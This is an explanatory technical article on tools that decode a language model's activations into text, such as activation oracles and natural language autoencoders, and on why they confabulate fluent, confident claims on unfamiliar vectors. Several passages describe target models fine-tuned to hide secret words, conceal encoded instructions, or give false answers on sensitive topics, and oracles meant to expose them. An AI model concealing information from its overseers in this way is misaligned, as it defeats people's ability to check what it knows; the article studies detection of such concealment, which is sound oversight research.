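# Decoding a Language Model's Internal Representations into Text Outside the Training Distribution

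## How internal representations are turned into text, and what "outside the training distribution" means

A language model such as Claude or GPT computes with vectors, long lists of numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. Since about 2020, researchers have built tools that turn these vectors into words. The newest tools write several paragraphs of English about a single vector. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used one while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It is an open question how far to trust these paragraphs, particularly when the vector is unlike those the tool was trained on.

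In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) ran their tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), on a passage about Korean historical records. The NLA described the passage as referring to "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the official annals of Korea's Joseon dynasty. The passage did not cite these annals, although they are real and a passage of that kind might well cite them. Researchers call a specific claim that is false or unsupported a confabulation.

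### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model that is small by present standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 48 layers, and vectors of 1,600 numbers.

Each layer works on the vectors in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other token positions, and then a small network (the MLP) processes each position on its own. Both steps add their result to the vector that came in. In the notation of Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, with $h^{\ell}$ for the vectors after layer $\ell$ and MSA for attention:

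$$\hat h^{\ell} = \mathrm{MSA}^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1}) + h^{\ell-1}, \qquad h^{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\hat h^{\ell}) + \hat h^{\ell}$$

This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the model's vector at one layer and one token position as it processes text. Many papers call this a "hidden state" or "internal representation". The target model is the model whose activations someone wants to read.

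After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores $z$ into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In any decoder that writes more than one word this way, each later word depends on the earlier ones as well as on the activation.

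### The decoders

The logit lens takes an activation from the middle of the target model and applies the model's own output matrix, which is normally applied after the last layer. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, write the result as $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U f(h))$, where $W_U$ is the output matrix and $f$ leaves the activation $h$ unchanged. A variant, the tuned lens, first fits a simple correction $f$ for each layer. Both methods produce a ranking of single tokens. In early layers, the ranking is much less accurate and often hard to interpret.

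Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from early 2024, use the whole language model to describe the activation, still without training it to do so. The user writes a second prompt that contains a placeholder token and a request, such as to repeat or summarise the message at the placeholder. At a chosen layer, the method replaces the placeholder's vector with the activation, which is called injection, and the model then continues generating text. A language model used this way is called a verbalizer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried this on the last token of "Alexander the Great" and got Great Britain, the Great Depression and finally Alexander from successive layers. They warn that the computation after the injection can add information that wasn't in the activation. Chen and colleagues had the same problem with the output "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation may contain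 all of that, or only "Mount Everest", with the model adding the rest as a likely continuation.

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that researchers have trained, on examples with known answers, to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used about a million examples. Their oracle takes a prompt such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" along with one or more activations, and their injection adds to the placeholder's vector instead of replacing it:

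$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert \,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the placeholder's own vector and $v$ is the activation. The formula keeps the direction of $v$ and discards its length. An oracle adds more of its own information to the answer than a patched model does, because it has learned what answers usually look like and the question suggests a plausible one. It can also take a shortcut called text inversion, in which it recovers the source text from the activation and answers from that text, without reading any deeper state. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes these steps explicit by having one model reconstruct the source text and a separate question-answering model work from the reconstruction, which a person can inspect.

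NLAs do without the questions. The verbalizer writes a free description of an activation, and a second model, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training favours descriptions from which the reconstructor comes close. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

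where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the mean activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time, and 1 is perfect. The score contains no check on whether the sentences are true. An NLA writes around 500 tokens about one vector, which leaves a great deal of room for the verbalizer's own contribution.

Decoders of sentence embeddings come from translation and search, and they do not fit neatly into this order. An encoder turns a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector, and a decoder writes the sentence back out. *SONAR* (2023) did this for text and speech in many languages, and *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to about 4,200 language varieties. These systems are designed to produce decodable vectors, whereas a target model's activations serve to help predict tokens. When the vectors have enough capacity,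 decoding can be close to perfect. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (Pathak, Jain and Berg, 2026) stores a text of up to 1,024 tokens in 256 vectors and recovers up to 97.4% of test documents word for word. On encodings of real text like these, the decoder's own tendencies have little visible effect on the output.

### What can lie outside the training distribution

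A decoder is trained on a sample of vectors. For an NLA, these are activations from one layer of one target model, collected over a large body of text. Vectors similar to the sample are in-distribution and the others are out-of-distribution, though there is no sharp line between the two.

In untrained patching, the injected vector is often unfamiliar to the decoder from the start. Chen and colleagues take activations from any layer and inject them at layer 3, on the hypothesis that all layers share roughly one format. The hypothesis has limits, since an untrained copy of the target model wrote nonsense when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it an activation in place of a token's input vector. They had to train the copy on summaries before the main training could begin. An unfamiliar vector therefore does not always produce fluent text, and the result depends a good deal on what the decoder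 has already learned to do with such vectors.

The term "out-of-distribution" is also incomplete unless one says what differs from the training data. The most familiar difference is in the source text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recover text from activations using 8.8 million passages from a web-search data set. They then applied it to short factual prompts, such as ones about a country's currency, and expected imperfect reconstructions because these prompts were a different kind of text. For the Claude NLAs, about 95% of the training text resembled the general text that language models are first trained on. A transcript of an AI agent calling software tools is therefore probably further from their training data than a page of Korean history.

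Activations can also fall outside the training distribution when the text is ordinary but the target model has changed. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on activations from an original model, then applied them to fine-tuned copies, which had received further training on a small extra data set. One test used 20 copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B, each trained to hint at a secret word but never state it. The word was absent from the prompt, so an oracle could find it only by reading something that fine-tuning had put into the activations.

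Even when the text and the model are both familiar, the activation may come from an unusual layer or have an unusual length. The same oracles were trained on activations from layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of the target model's depth. On classification questions, they also did well at 33% and 66%, but much worse at 0% and 10%. Karvonen and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop: early layers hold less of the relevant information, and the oracle never learned to read them. The results do not distinguish between the two. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B occasionally produces activations far longer than its typical ones. NLAs and oracles both rescale a vector before injecting it, so the verbalizer receives no sign that the original length was unusual.

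A decoder can also be given a vector that no text produced. For example, subtracting the original model's activation on a prompt from a fine-tuned model's activation on the same prompt gives a vector that represents the change between them, which neither model ever held as an activation. Karvonen and colleagues gave such differences to oracles that had never trained on one, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies NLAs to them. Because of the rescaling, even a tiny difference, possibly little more than numerical noise, reaches the oracle at the same length as a full activation. Steering is a milder case, because researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and the sum is still partly a real activation. In *SONAR-LLM* (2025), a model predicts the embedding of the next sentence and a frozen SONAR decoder turns it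 into words, although no encoder ever computed that vector from a sentence.

The question put to an oracle can also fall outside its training distribution. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on questions about topics such as sentiment and verb tense, then tested them on questions about the language of a sentence or the topic of a news story. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who trained their own oracles, found that merely rephrasing a question moved evaluation scores by about 10% in either direction. For example, "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" produced different results. NLAs avoid this kind of shift because they always receive the same prompt.

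These shifts tend to occur together. When Karvonen and colleagues looked for models that had learned to give bad advice, the target models were fine-tuned copies, the vectors were differences, and the question was "Can you describe what is happening in this text?", even though a difference vector does not represent a text. If the answer were wrong, it would be hard to tell which of the three shifts was responsible.

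A decoder can also give a wrong answer when none of them applies. For the Korean passage, the NLA's description was wrong about the annals, even though the NLA had trained on that kind of text and the activation came from its own target model. Any estimate of the harm from unfamiliar vectors has to start from the errors decoders already make on familiar ones.

### Fluent, confident, true and grounded

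Verbalizers are language models, so they can write fluently even when they describe a vector wrongly. The fluency of their text is therefore weak evidence about the vector.

Confidence can mean the tone of the text or the probability that the decoder gives to its own words or answers, and the two can differ. Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracle, which was not trained to express uncertainty, will often give an answer even when its confidence is low. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that the answer comes without any measure of confidence, so a reader can judge only by its tone. The probabilities can be informative, though the text does not show them. *Scaling and Distilling Text Embeddings for Better Diffusibility* (2026) reports that vectors from a generative model sometimes lay far from the vector of any candidate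 word. The decoder often turned these into a wrong word or gave its choice a low probability. On real word vectors, its top choice had a probability of at least 0.98, so a value below 0.6 was a warning sign. Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes truths about the input text, truths about the hidden state, and truths about the model's whole process, such as what it plans or intends. Anyone with the transcript can check the first kind. The other two are harder to check, and they are usually what an overseer wants to know. The claim about the Joseon annals is false as a description of the passage. The activation may still have represented the annals, perhaps as an association with the topic, in which case a similarly worded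 claim about the hidden state would have been true.

A claim is grounded when it is true and the decoder writes it because of information in the activation. The baseline for comparison is the language prior, which is what the decoder would have written from its training and the text so far, without any information from the activation. A true claim that the prior would have produced anyway is not grounded.

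| Decoded text | Fluent | Confident in tone | True | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The passage concerns Joseon dynasty records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| The passage refers to *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* | Yes | Yes | No | No, though it carries information about the topic |
| "Book", for a fine-tuned model whose word is "book" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, since "book" turns up for many other models |
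| Users chose the name "C4YOURSELF" because it sticks in the mind | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Garbled output from an NLA that began without training on summaries | No | Cannot be judged | No readable claim | No claim to ground, though it carries information |

A false claim like the one about the annals can still help the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from NLA descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did the most damage, but deleting false claims related to the passage did more damage than deleting unrelated ones, which suggests that a wrong detail can still carry part of the right theme. The pattern varied between texts, so it is weak evidence about any single claim. In the garbled case, the reconstructions improved during training even as the text became incoherent, so the reconstructor could use output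 that a human could not.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a control analysis in which, for one target model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 40% of the descriptions for fine-tuned copies with some other word also mentioned "book". A correct "book" is therefore weak evidence that the NLA read anything, and the paper attributes the method's apparent success on that word to these false mentions.

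Li and colleagues produced the same effect deliberately. They fine-tuned target models on invented people, then used a trained verbalizer to answer questions about them. When the invented facts suited the names, the verbalizer gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%. In the version of this data set that Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt, "Ahmed Hassan" comes from Egypt before the shuffle and from Italy after it. A verbalizer that recovers the name from the activation and answers "Egypt" from general knowledge is correct before the shuffle and incorrect after it, even though it recovers the same information both times.

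Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, and it produced the "C4YOURSELF" line, which had nothing to do with the conversation. They found such fabrications harder to interpret than an NLA's, because the oracle can make up a story based on the question.

A decoder can also leave things out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) stresses that a concept may be present in an activation without appearing in the oracle's answer. A description that never mentions deception is therefore poor evidence that the activation contains none.

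## Why a decoder stays fluent and confident when the vector tells it little

A verbalizer can write a normal-looking description of a vector even when it can extract almost no information from it. Several ordinary features of the verbalizer's design contribute to this. The earliest is injection, which discards one of the few signs that a vector is unusual.

### Injection removes the vector's length

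The injection formula of Karvonen and colleagues, $h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,v/\lVert v\rVert$, rescales the activation $v$ to the length of the placeholder's own vector $h$ before adding it. For example, the activation (3, 4) has length 5, and (0.003, 0.004) is a thousand times shorter. Dividing each by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), so the oracle receives identical input in both cases. The only exception is an exact zero vector, for which the formula divides by zero and the programmer has to decide what happens.

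The length of the sum reveals little either. If $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $v$, then

$$\lVert h'\rVert = \lVert h\rVert\sqrt{2+2\cos\theta}$$

With thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so their cosine is near 0 and the sum is about 1.41 times as long as $h$. This is true both for a random vector and for a real activation that has no particular relation to the placeholder.

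Karvonen and colleagues chose this design partly so that one oracle could accept activations from several layers, as well as differences between activations, without a separate calibration for each. They had also tried replacing the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it, but during training the vectors at those positions grew about 20 times longer when the injection came after the first layer, and about 100,000 times longer when it came after the second. Adding a vector of matched length fixed the problem.

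NLAs lose the length in a slightly different way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace the placeholder's input vector with the activation's direction multiplied by a constant:

$$h' = \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad \alpha \approx \text{75th percentile of } \lVert v\rVert \text{ over a large corpus}$$

The percentile is their rule of thumb for open models, and it means that about three-quarters of ordinary activations are lengthened before they reach the verbalizer. The constant is also much larger than the length of a normal token vector, which they suspect helps the activation pass through the verbalizer's early layers mostly unchanged. Later training doesn't recover the information about original length, because the reconstructor's targets are also rescaled to length 1 and the verbalizer gets no reward for mentioning that a vector was unusually short or long.

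Injection strength affects how much the verbalizer relies on the activation. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) injected activations more strongly than the formula above does. Overall performance improved only slightly, but the score for avoiding invented details rose from 79% to 85%. They guess that language models usually spread weight over many tokens and rarely have to take a whole answer from one. If so, the language prior can outweigh even an informative activation at normal strength. Stronger injection doesn't help separate good vectors from bad ones, however, because it amplifies meaningless vectors just as much.

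### What the training target leaves open

Oracles learn from pairs of an activation $v$ and a text $z$, such as the answer to a question. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the verbalizer gives to the correct text. For a verbalizer with weights $\theta$ and training data $D$, the loss splits into two parts:

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(v,z)\sim D}\log p_\theta(z\mid v) = \mathbb{E}_{v\sim D}\Big[H\big(p_D(\cdot\mid v)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_D(\cdot\mid v)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid v)\big)\Big]$$

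Here $p_D(z\mid v)$ is the frequency of text $z$ among examples with activation $v$ in the data. (The probabilities are also conditioned on the question, but omitting it doesn't affect the argument.) The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the text remains once the activation is known, and training can't change it. The KL divergence is zero when the verbalizer's probabilities equal the data's and positive otherwise. Training therefore pushes the verbalizer's probabilities towards the data's frequencies, but only for activations that occur in the data.

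Vectors that never occur in the training data have no weight in this average. Two verbalizers could agree on every training activation, write completely different things about a random vector, and have the same loss. What a verbalizer writes about such a vector depends on how its network extrapolates and on the model it started from. That model is usually a chat model, which already writes good English after almost any prompt, and training doesn't penalize this ability. Extrapolation can go well even though the loss doesn't guarantee it. For example, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles recovered some of the fine-tuned models' secret words.

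Even on familiar activations, the verbalizer learns to write the text paired with each activation in training, and that text may omit much of what the activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes oracles trained on activations from models that were hiding a word such as "leaf" or "moon". For one group of target models, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. An oracle trained on a model hiding that same word named it 35% of the time, and one trained on a model hiding a different word named it 71% of the time. The word could often still be recovered from inside the oracle. A plausible explanation is that the word left a trace in all the training activations but never helped to predict the training answers, so the oracle could ignore it without doing worse in training.

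NLAs use cross-entropy only in the first stage of training, on summaries. The main stage is reinforcement learning that rewards close reconstruction, and it also uses only activations from ordinary text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 Alignment Forum post, tested how much the first stage matters by training an NLA for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on deliberately false summaries in that stage. This NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normally trained one, but a Claude model acting as judge rejected 99.3% of its claims about the text. Learning to reconstruct activations well did little to correct the kind of text the verbalizer had first learned to write.

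### Guessing about familiar vectors

A decoder can produce confident errors even without a shift in distribution. Suppose an activation encodes that a passage mentions a king of a certain dynasty, but not which king. Among training activations like this one, the text named king A 40% of the time, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%. A verbalizer that minimizes cross-entropy gives the four names those same probabilities.

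When it samples a name, it writes A 40% of the time and is right in 40% of those cases, and likewise for the others. Its overall accuracy is the sum of the squares:

$$0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30$$

The verbalizer names a king every time and is wrong 70% of the time. It is still perfectly calibrated, because each name is right as often as its probability implies. The reader sees the name without its probability, so they can't tell whether the activation identified the king. Always choosing the most likely name would raise accuracy to 40%, but the text would look just as certain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample from the full distribution, and they report this type of error, in which an NLA's output includes a false claim that a passage about a dynasty mentions a specific king.

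The verbalizer could avoid the error by writing "a king of this dynasty", but it will be that general only as often as its training texts are, and their writer had more information. For the NLAs, Claude Opus 4.5 read each passage and wrote the summary, while the verbalizer received a single activation from the passage's last token. Claude was instructed to be specific and precise, and invited to quote. One training passage describes a political purge in Korea and breaks off in the middle of the phrase "Annals of the Joseon". Claude's summary of it mentions arrests on November 15, 1519. Whether or not the final activation contains that date, the example trains the verbalizer to include one.

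Bauer and colleagues have a similar complaint about LatentQA, a question-and-answer dataset that Karvonen and colleagues used for part of their training. Many of its questions are about details of a long prompt that are hard to retrieve from the activations, so training on them may directly reward guessing. The largest part of the oracle's training, about 600,000 of the million examples, has the same weakness. In these examples, the oracle has to predict the tokens before or after an activation, often more than a dozen of them. A single vector will seldom determine that much text, so the oracle has to fill in the rest with likely words.

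Guesses also affect what comes after them, because the probability of a whole text is a product in which each token depends on the earlier ones:

$$p(z\mid v)=\prod_t p(z_t\mid z_{<t},\,v)$$

where $z_{<t}$ is the text so far. Suppose the verbalizer picks king C, with probability 0.2, and goes on to write four facts about his reign. Given the name, general knowledge makes each fact nearly certain, say 0.98. The average probability over the five items is 0.82, which looks healthy. The chance that the passage is really about this king and these facts is $0.2 \times 0.98^4$, or about 0.18. The activation remains available throughout, but it never distinguished between the kings, so it can't correct the name. The four facts agree with one another because they all follow from one guess, and a reader could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

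Real answers sometimes follow the same pattern, with a roughly correct theme and invented details. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave an oracle activations from a model that was working out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan. The oracle named the number of fish in a pond when asked what the model was uncertain about, and the number of eggs laid by two hens when asked what alternatives the model was considering. The activations may have conveyed little beyond a word problem about counting.

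### Where the high probabilities come from

Because softmax probabilities always add up to 1, a verbalizer can't leave the next token blank when it has too little information, and some word always gets the probability. For a perfectly trained verbalizer, Bayes' rule separates the two influences on that word. With $c$ for the prompt and the text so far:

$$\log p(z_t\mid c,v) = \log p(z_t\mid c) + \log\frac{p(v\mid z_t,c)}{p(v\mid c)}$$

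The first term on the right is the language prior, and the second is the evidence from the activation. If the activation favours no token over any other, the second term is zero for all of them and the verbalizer writes from the prior alone. The prior can still be extremely confident. After "the Joseon", it may well give "dynasty" a probability of 0.99.

The prior can also hide evidence that the activation does supply. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen models tended to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On a test for sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, the original oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" ranked a sycophantic case above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time. The activation was moving the scores in the right direction, though rarely far enough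 to change the default answer.

Confidence depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Multiplying the earlier example's scores of 2, 1 and 0 by five raises the top token's probability from 0.67 to 0.99, although the ranking is the same and the network has no new information. Anything that scales up the scores will make a network look more certain.

In image classification, there is a well-known theorem about how this happens far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function within each. If one starts with an input $x$ and multiplies it by an ever larger number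 $t$, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the score of each class $k$ is a straight line in $t$:

$$z_k(t) = a_k t + b_k$$

Unless two classes have exactly the same slope, the gap between the top score and the others grows without limit, and softmax confidence approaches 1 even though the inputs resemble nothing the classifier was trained on. By the theorem, this happens for almost every starting input under a mild condition that rules out such ties.

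This argument doesn't carry over directly to a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all normalise a vector before each attention step, each MLP and the final output matrix. Apart from some learned weights and a tiny constant, the operation on a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers is

$$N(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N(tx) = N(x)\ \text{ for every } t>0$$

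The result always has length $\sqrt d$, so the output matrix only receives vectors of bounded length. The scores are therefore bounded too, however long the input vector is. In oracles and NLAs, injection has already fixed the vector's length.

The injected vector's length still has a limited effect. Each layer adds its result to the running vector, so a longer injected vector changes proportionally less as it passes through the layers. This fits the finding that both kinds of verbalizer respond to injection strength. But as the strength increases, the normalised vector approaches a fixed limit that depends on the injected vector's direction, so raising the strength further has almost no effect.

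The ceiling also doesn't guarantee modest confidence, since a gap of 5 between the top two scores is enough for a probability of 0.99, and language models routinely exceed that gap. The outcome depends on where the vector points. A random direction has a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$ with any particular direction that the verbalizer responds to, or about 0.016 for the 4,096 numbers in a vector of Qwen3-8B. If such a weak match has no effect, the verbalizer would fall back on its prior and write much the same thing about every random vector. But the network responds to many directions at once, so small accidental matches could add up. It would then write something different each time, perhaps with high probability. The text could be fluent in either case.

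Some of the evidence from oracles looks like the first pattern. Jakkli and colleagues gave a model arithmetic problems and asked the oracle which number the model was about to produce. For four problems with the answers −8369, 909, 2408 and 138, the oracle's output was "the number 10" every time. The researchers caution that the right number may have ranked high among the oracle's candidates, but they didn't check. The activations were also real, so the test is only suggestive about random ones.

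Asking the oracle how sure it is doesn't help identify wrong answers. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp had their oracles rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" in essentially every case, although only 22% of its answers were right. They attribute this to chat models' tendency to state high confidence whether or not they are correct, which the oracle inherits along with their fluency.

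### Training examples always have an answer

Verbalizers get very little training in reporting that a vector is uninformative. Of the million examples that Karvonen and colleagues used, 600,000 are about surrounding text and always have some tokens to predict. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about sentiment, verb tense, the truth of a statement and similar properties. The remaining 64,000 ask about a model's instructions and have definite answers such as "Formal and professional". If the right answer is never "the activation does not show this", cross-entropy pushes that answer's probability towards zero on the training activations. The loss is not computed on other activations, and there is no particular reason for the probability to be higher there.

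In the NLAs, the verbalizer's fixed prompt requires an explanation of four or five text snippets. The summaries it first learned from have the same format, because Claude had to list the four or five most important features of each passage. The verbalizer therefore writes four or five snippets even for an activation with one clear theme, and it must fill them all.

Reinforcement learning does little to discourage an NLA from making up details. If the NLA wrote only that the vector was uninformative, the reconstructor could do no better than predict an average activation, for an FVE of about 0. A description with the right theme and a made-up king would score higher. The made-up name might lower the reward by making the reconstruction worse, but the reconstructor trains on these same descriptions and can learn to ignore names that are usually wrong. The made-up name would then no longer lower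 the reward. This fits Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning.

Adding examples of empty vectors is difficult because nobody has reliable labels for real activations. The text shows what the model has read, but a given activation may lack a fact from the text, or contain it in a form that no current method can find. Researchers could easily generate random vectors and label them as uninformative, but the verbalizer might then learn to recognise random noise and go on guessing about real activations that lack the answer.

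Bauer and colleagues instead tried to remove the unanswerable questions from training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second part. The question had to be plausibly answerable from the first part's activations but not from its words. Replacing LatentQA with this data raised the oracle's score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, from 0.244 to 0.310. This was the largest gain from any single change they made. Training on this data should also reward guessing less. But an oracle trained only on answerable questions hasn't been trained to handle unanswerable ones, and an investigator who doesn't know what a model is hiding will ask many of them. The improved oracles still frequently invent details.

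Vague answers may partly replace "I don't know". When Jakkli and colleagues asked whether a model was uncertain, and told the oracle to say "not sure" if it wasn't sure, the oracle often replied that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of almost any mathematics problem. Like "a king of this dynasty", this is a safe answer, but unlike that phrase it carries hardly any information.

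### Tests with empty, random or swapped activations

The most direct test of this would be to give a verbalizer a random vector, a vector of zeros or an activation from the wrong text, and report what it writes and the probability it assigns to that text. Such tests appear to be scarce, and most controls in the literature address related questions instead.

Jakkli and colleagues studied Chinese models that give false answers on politically sensitive subjects, to see whether an oracle could recover the truth from the models' activations. When they ran the oracle without activations, its answers were as good or better, and it gave them more readily. The oracle was itself a fine-tuned Qwen model and had already learned the censored facts. The researchers suspect that oracle training had partly removed its tendency to withhold them. The result shows that an oracle can give fluent, correct answers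 with no input from the target model. It doesn't show what an oracle writes when it hasn't already learned the answer.

In another of their experiments, the activation changed while the words stayed the same. The researchers gave a model either a complete problem, such as one stating a swimming pool's length and width, or the same problem without the dimensions. The model then processed the same neutral phrase in both cases, and the researchers asked the oracle whether the model was missing any information. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 pairs, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete. Either the oracle failed to read the difference or the activations on the neutral phrase barely contained one, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

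Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp replace the empty-vector test with a calculation. Their oracles had to name the secret word of 20 target models, each with a different word. Without activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20. If $q_w$ is its probability of answering with word $w$, its average accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{w} q_w \le \frac{1}{20} = 5\%$$

because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The actual oracles scored between 17% and 65%, so they were certainly using the activations. The bound concerns accuracy only, and an oracle without activations could still be very sure of its one answer. The errors of the real oracles give some idea of what that answer might be. At least 98% of the wrong answers named none of the 20 words. Many were generic words such as "secret" and "password", often copied from the question.

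To choose the injection strength $\alpha$ in the NLA work, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some verbalizers on activations with the correct summaries and others, as a control, on activations with randomly reassigned summaries. A verbalizer that ignored its activation would do equally well on both, so the difference in final loss measures how much the activation helps. They picked the $\alpha$ that made this difference largest. The difference is an average over real activations and doesn't measure how a finished NLA describes a meaningless one.

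*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) ran similar controls outside verbalization. It moved activations from one model to another and measured whether the second model answered questions correctly. Random vectors of the right length reduced accuracy to zero, and activations from the wrong question also lowered it severely. A vector of normal length is evidently not enough to produce correct answers. These controls measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the wrong answers were fluent or confident.

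The choice of random vector matters as well. *SteerCheck* (2026), a study of steering vectors, compares a real direction with three kinds of control. One is a direction drawn evenly from the whole space, which preserves nothing but the length. Another is a random direction within the eight dimensions along which real activations vary most. For the third, the researchers take the differences between paired activations that would normally be averaged into a steering vector, and flip the sign of each at random before averaging:

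$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i d_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \pm 1$$

A direction from the whole space is probably the easiest control for a verbalizer to pass, because it resembles nothing in the training data. The other two controls share more structure with real activations, so they are more likely to make the verbalizer produce a specific false description.

Activations from unrelated text aren't a reliable substitute for an empty vector. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* includes a condition in which models with a secret word respond to unrelated requests. Simple classifiers could still identify the hidden word from the activations with nearly perfect accuracy, although they may have been recognising the individual model rather than the word. If an oracle names the secret word in this condition, it may be reading a real trace of the fine-tuning, so it would be a mistake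 to count the answer as an invention.

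## Activation oracles on unfamiliar models, texts and questions

Karvonen and colleagues released their activation oracles and described the training data in detail, so other researchers could test the oracles on models, texts and questions that the training did not cover. The results range from nearly perfect to no better than guessing. It is often unclear whether a correct answer came from text that the oracle recovered, from deeper information in the activation, or from the oracle's own knowledge.

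### The training recipe

Each oracle started as a copy of its target model: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B or Claude Haiku 3.5. For the three open models, Karvonen and colleagues trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. Training the Qwen3-8B adapter took about 10 hours on one H100 GPU. Every training activation came from an unmodified target model.

The million examples combine questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions and prediction of nearby tokens. The instructions are in a system prompt, which a chat model receives before a conversation. They might tell the model to talk like a pirate. The oracle then has to describe the assistant's tone from activations collected during the conversation. The yes-or-no questions come from seven existing data sets. One question is whether the statement "The city of Paris is in Italy" is true. Two-thirds of the yes-or-no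 examples supply a single activation from near the end of the text. With activations from the whole text, the oracle could solve many of the questions by text inversion.

The token-prediction examples use web text and chat and need no human labels, so researchers can produce as many as they like. The oracle also seems to learn something from them that it doesn't learn from the questions. When Karvonen and colleagues held the total at 400,000 examples and used token prediction for 60% of them, the Qwen3-8B oracle did better on most tests than one trained on questions alone. Training on the full million examples improved it further.

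### Reading fine-tuned models

The main test of transfer was whether these oracles could read models fine-tuned to keep a secret. Karvonen and colleagues demanded the secret word from models trained to hide one, collected activations as the model processed this demand, and asked the oracle "What is the secret word in this text?" Another model, based on Llama-3.3-70B, had learned to follow instructions written in base64, a simple code, without revealing them. The oracle had to state the instruction in English. In a third test, the target models had learned six facts about each of 100 invented people, shuffled so that names gave no clue. The oracle received activations from the sentence "My name is" followed by a name, and had to supply a fact such as the person's favourite food.

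| What the oracle had to find | Target model | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden word | Gemma-2-9B | 21% | 4% for the best interpretability baseline |
| Encoded instruction | Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 52% for the best interpretability baseline |
| Fact about an invented person | Three open models | About 14% | About 5% for an untrained copy |
| Fact about an invented person | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% | About the same with less varied training data |

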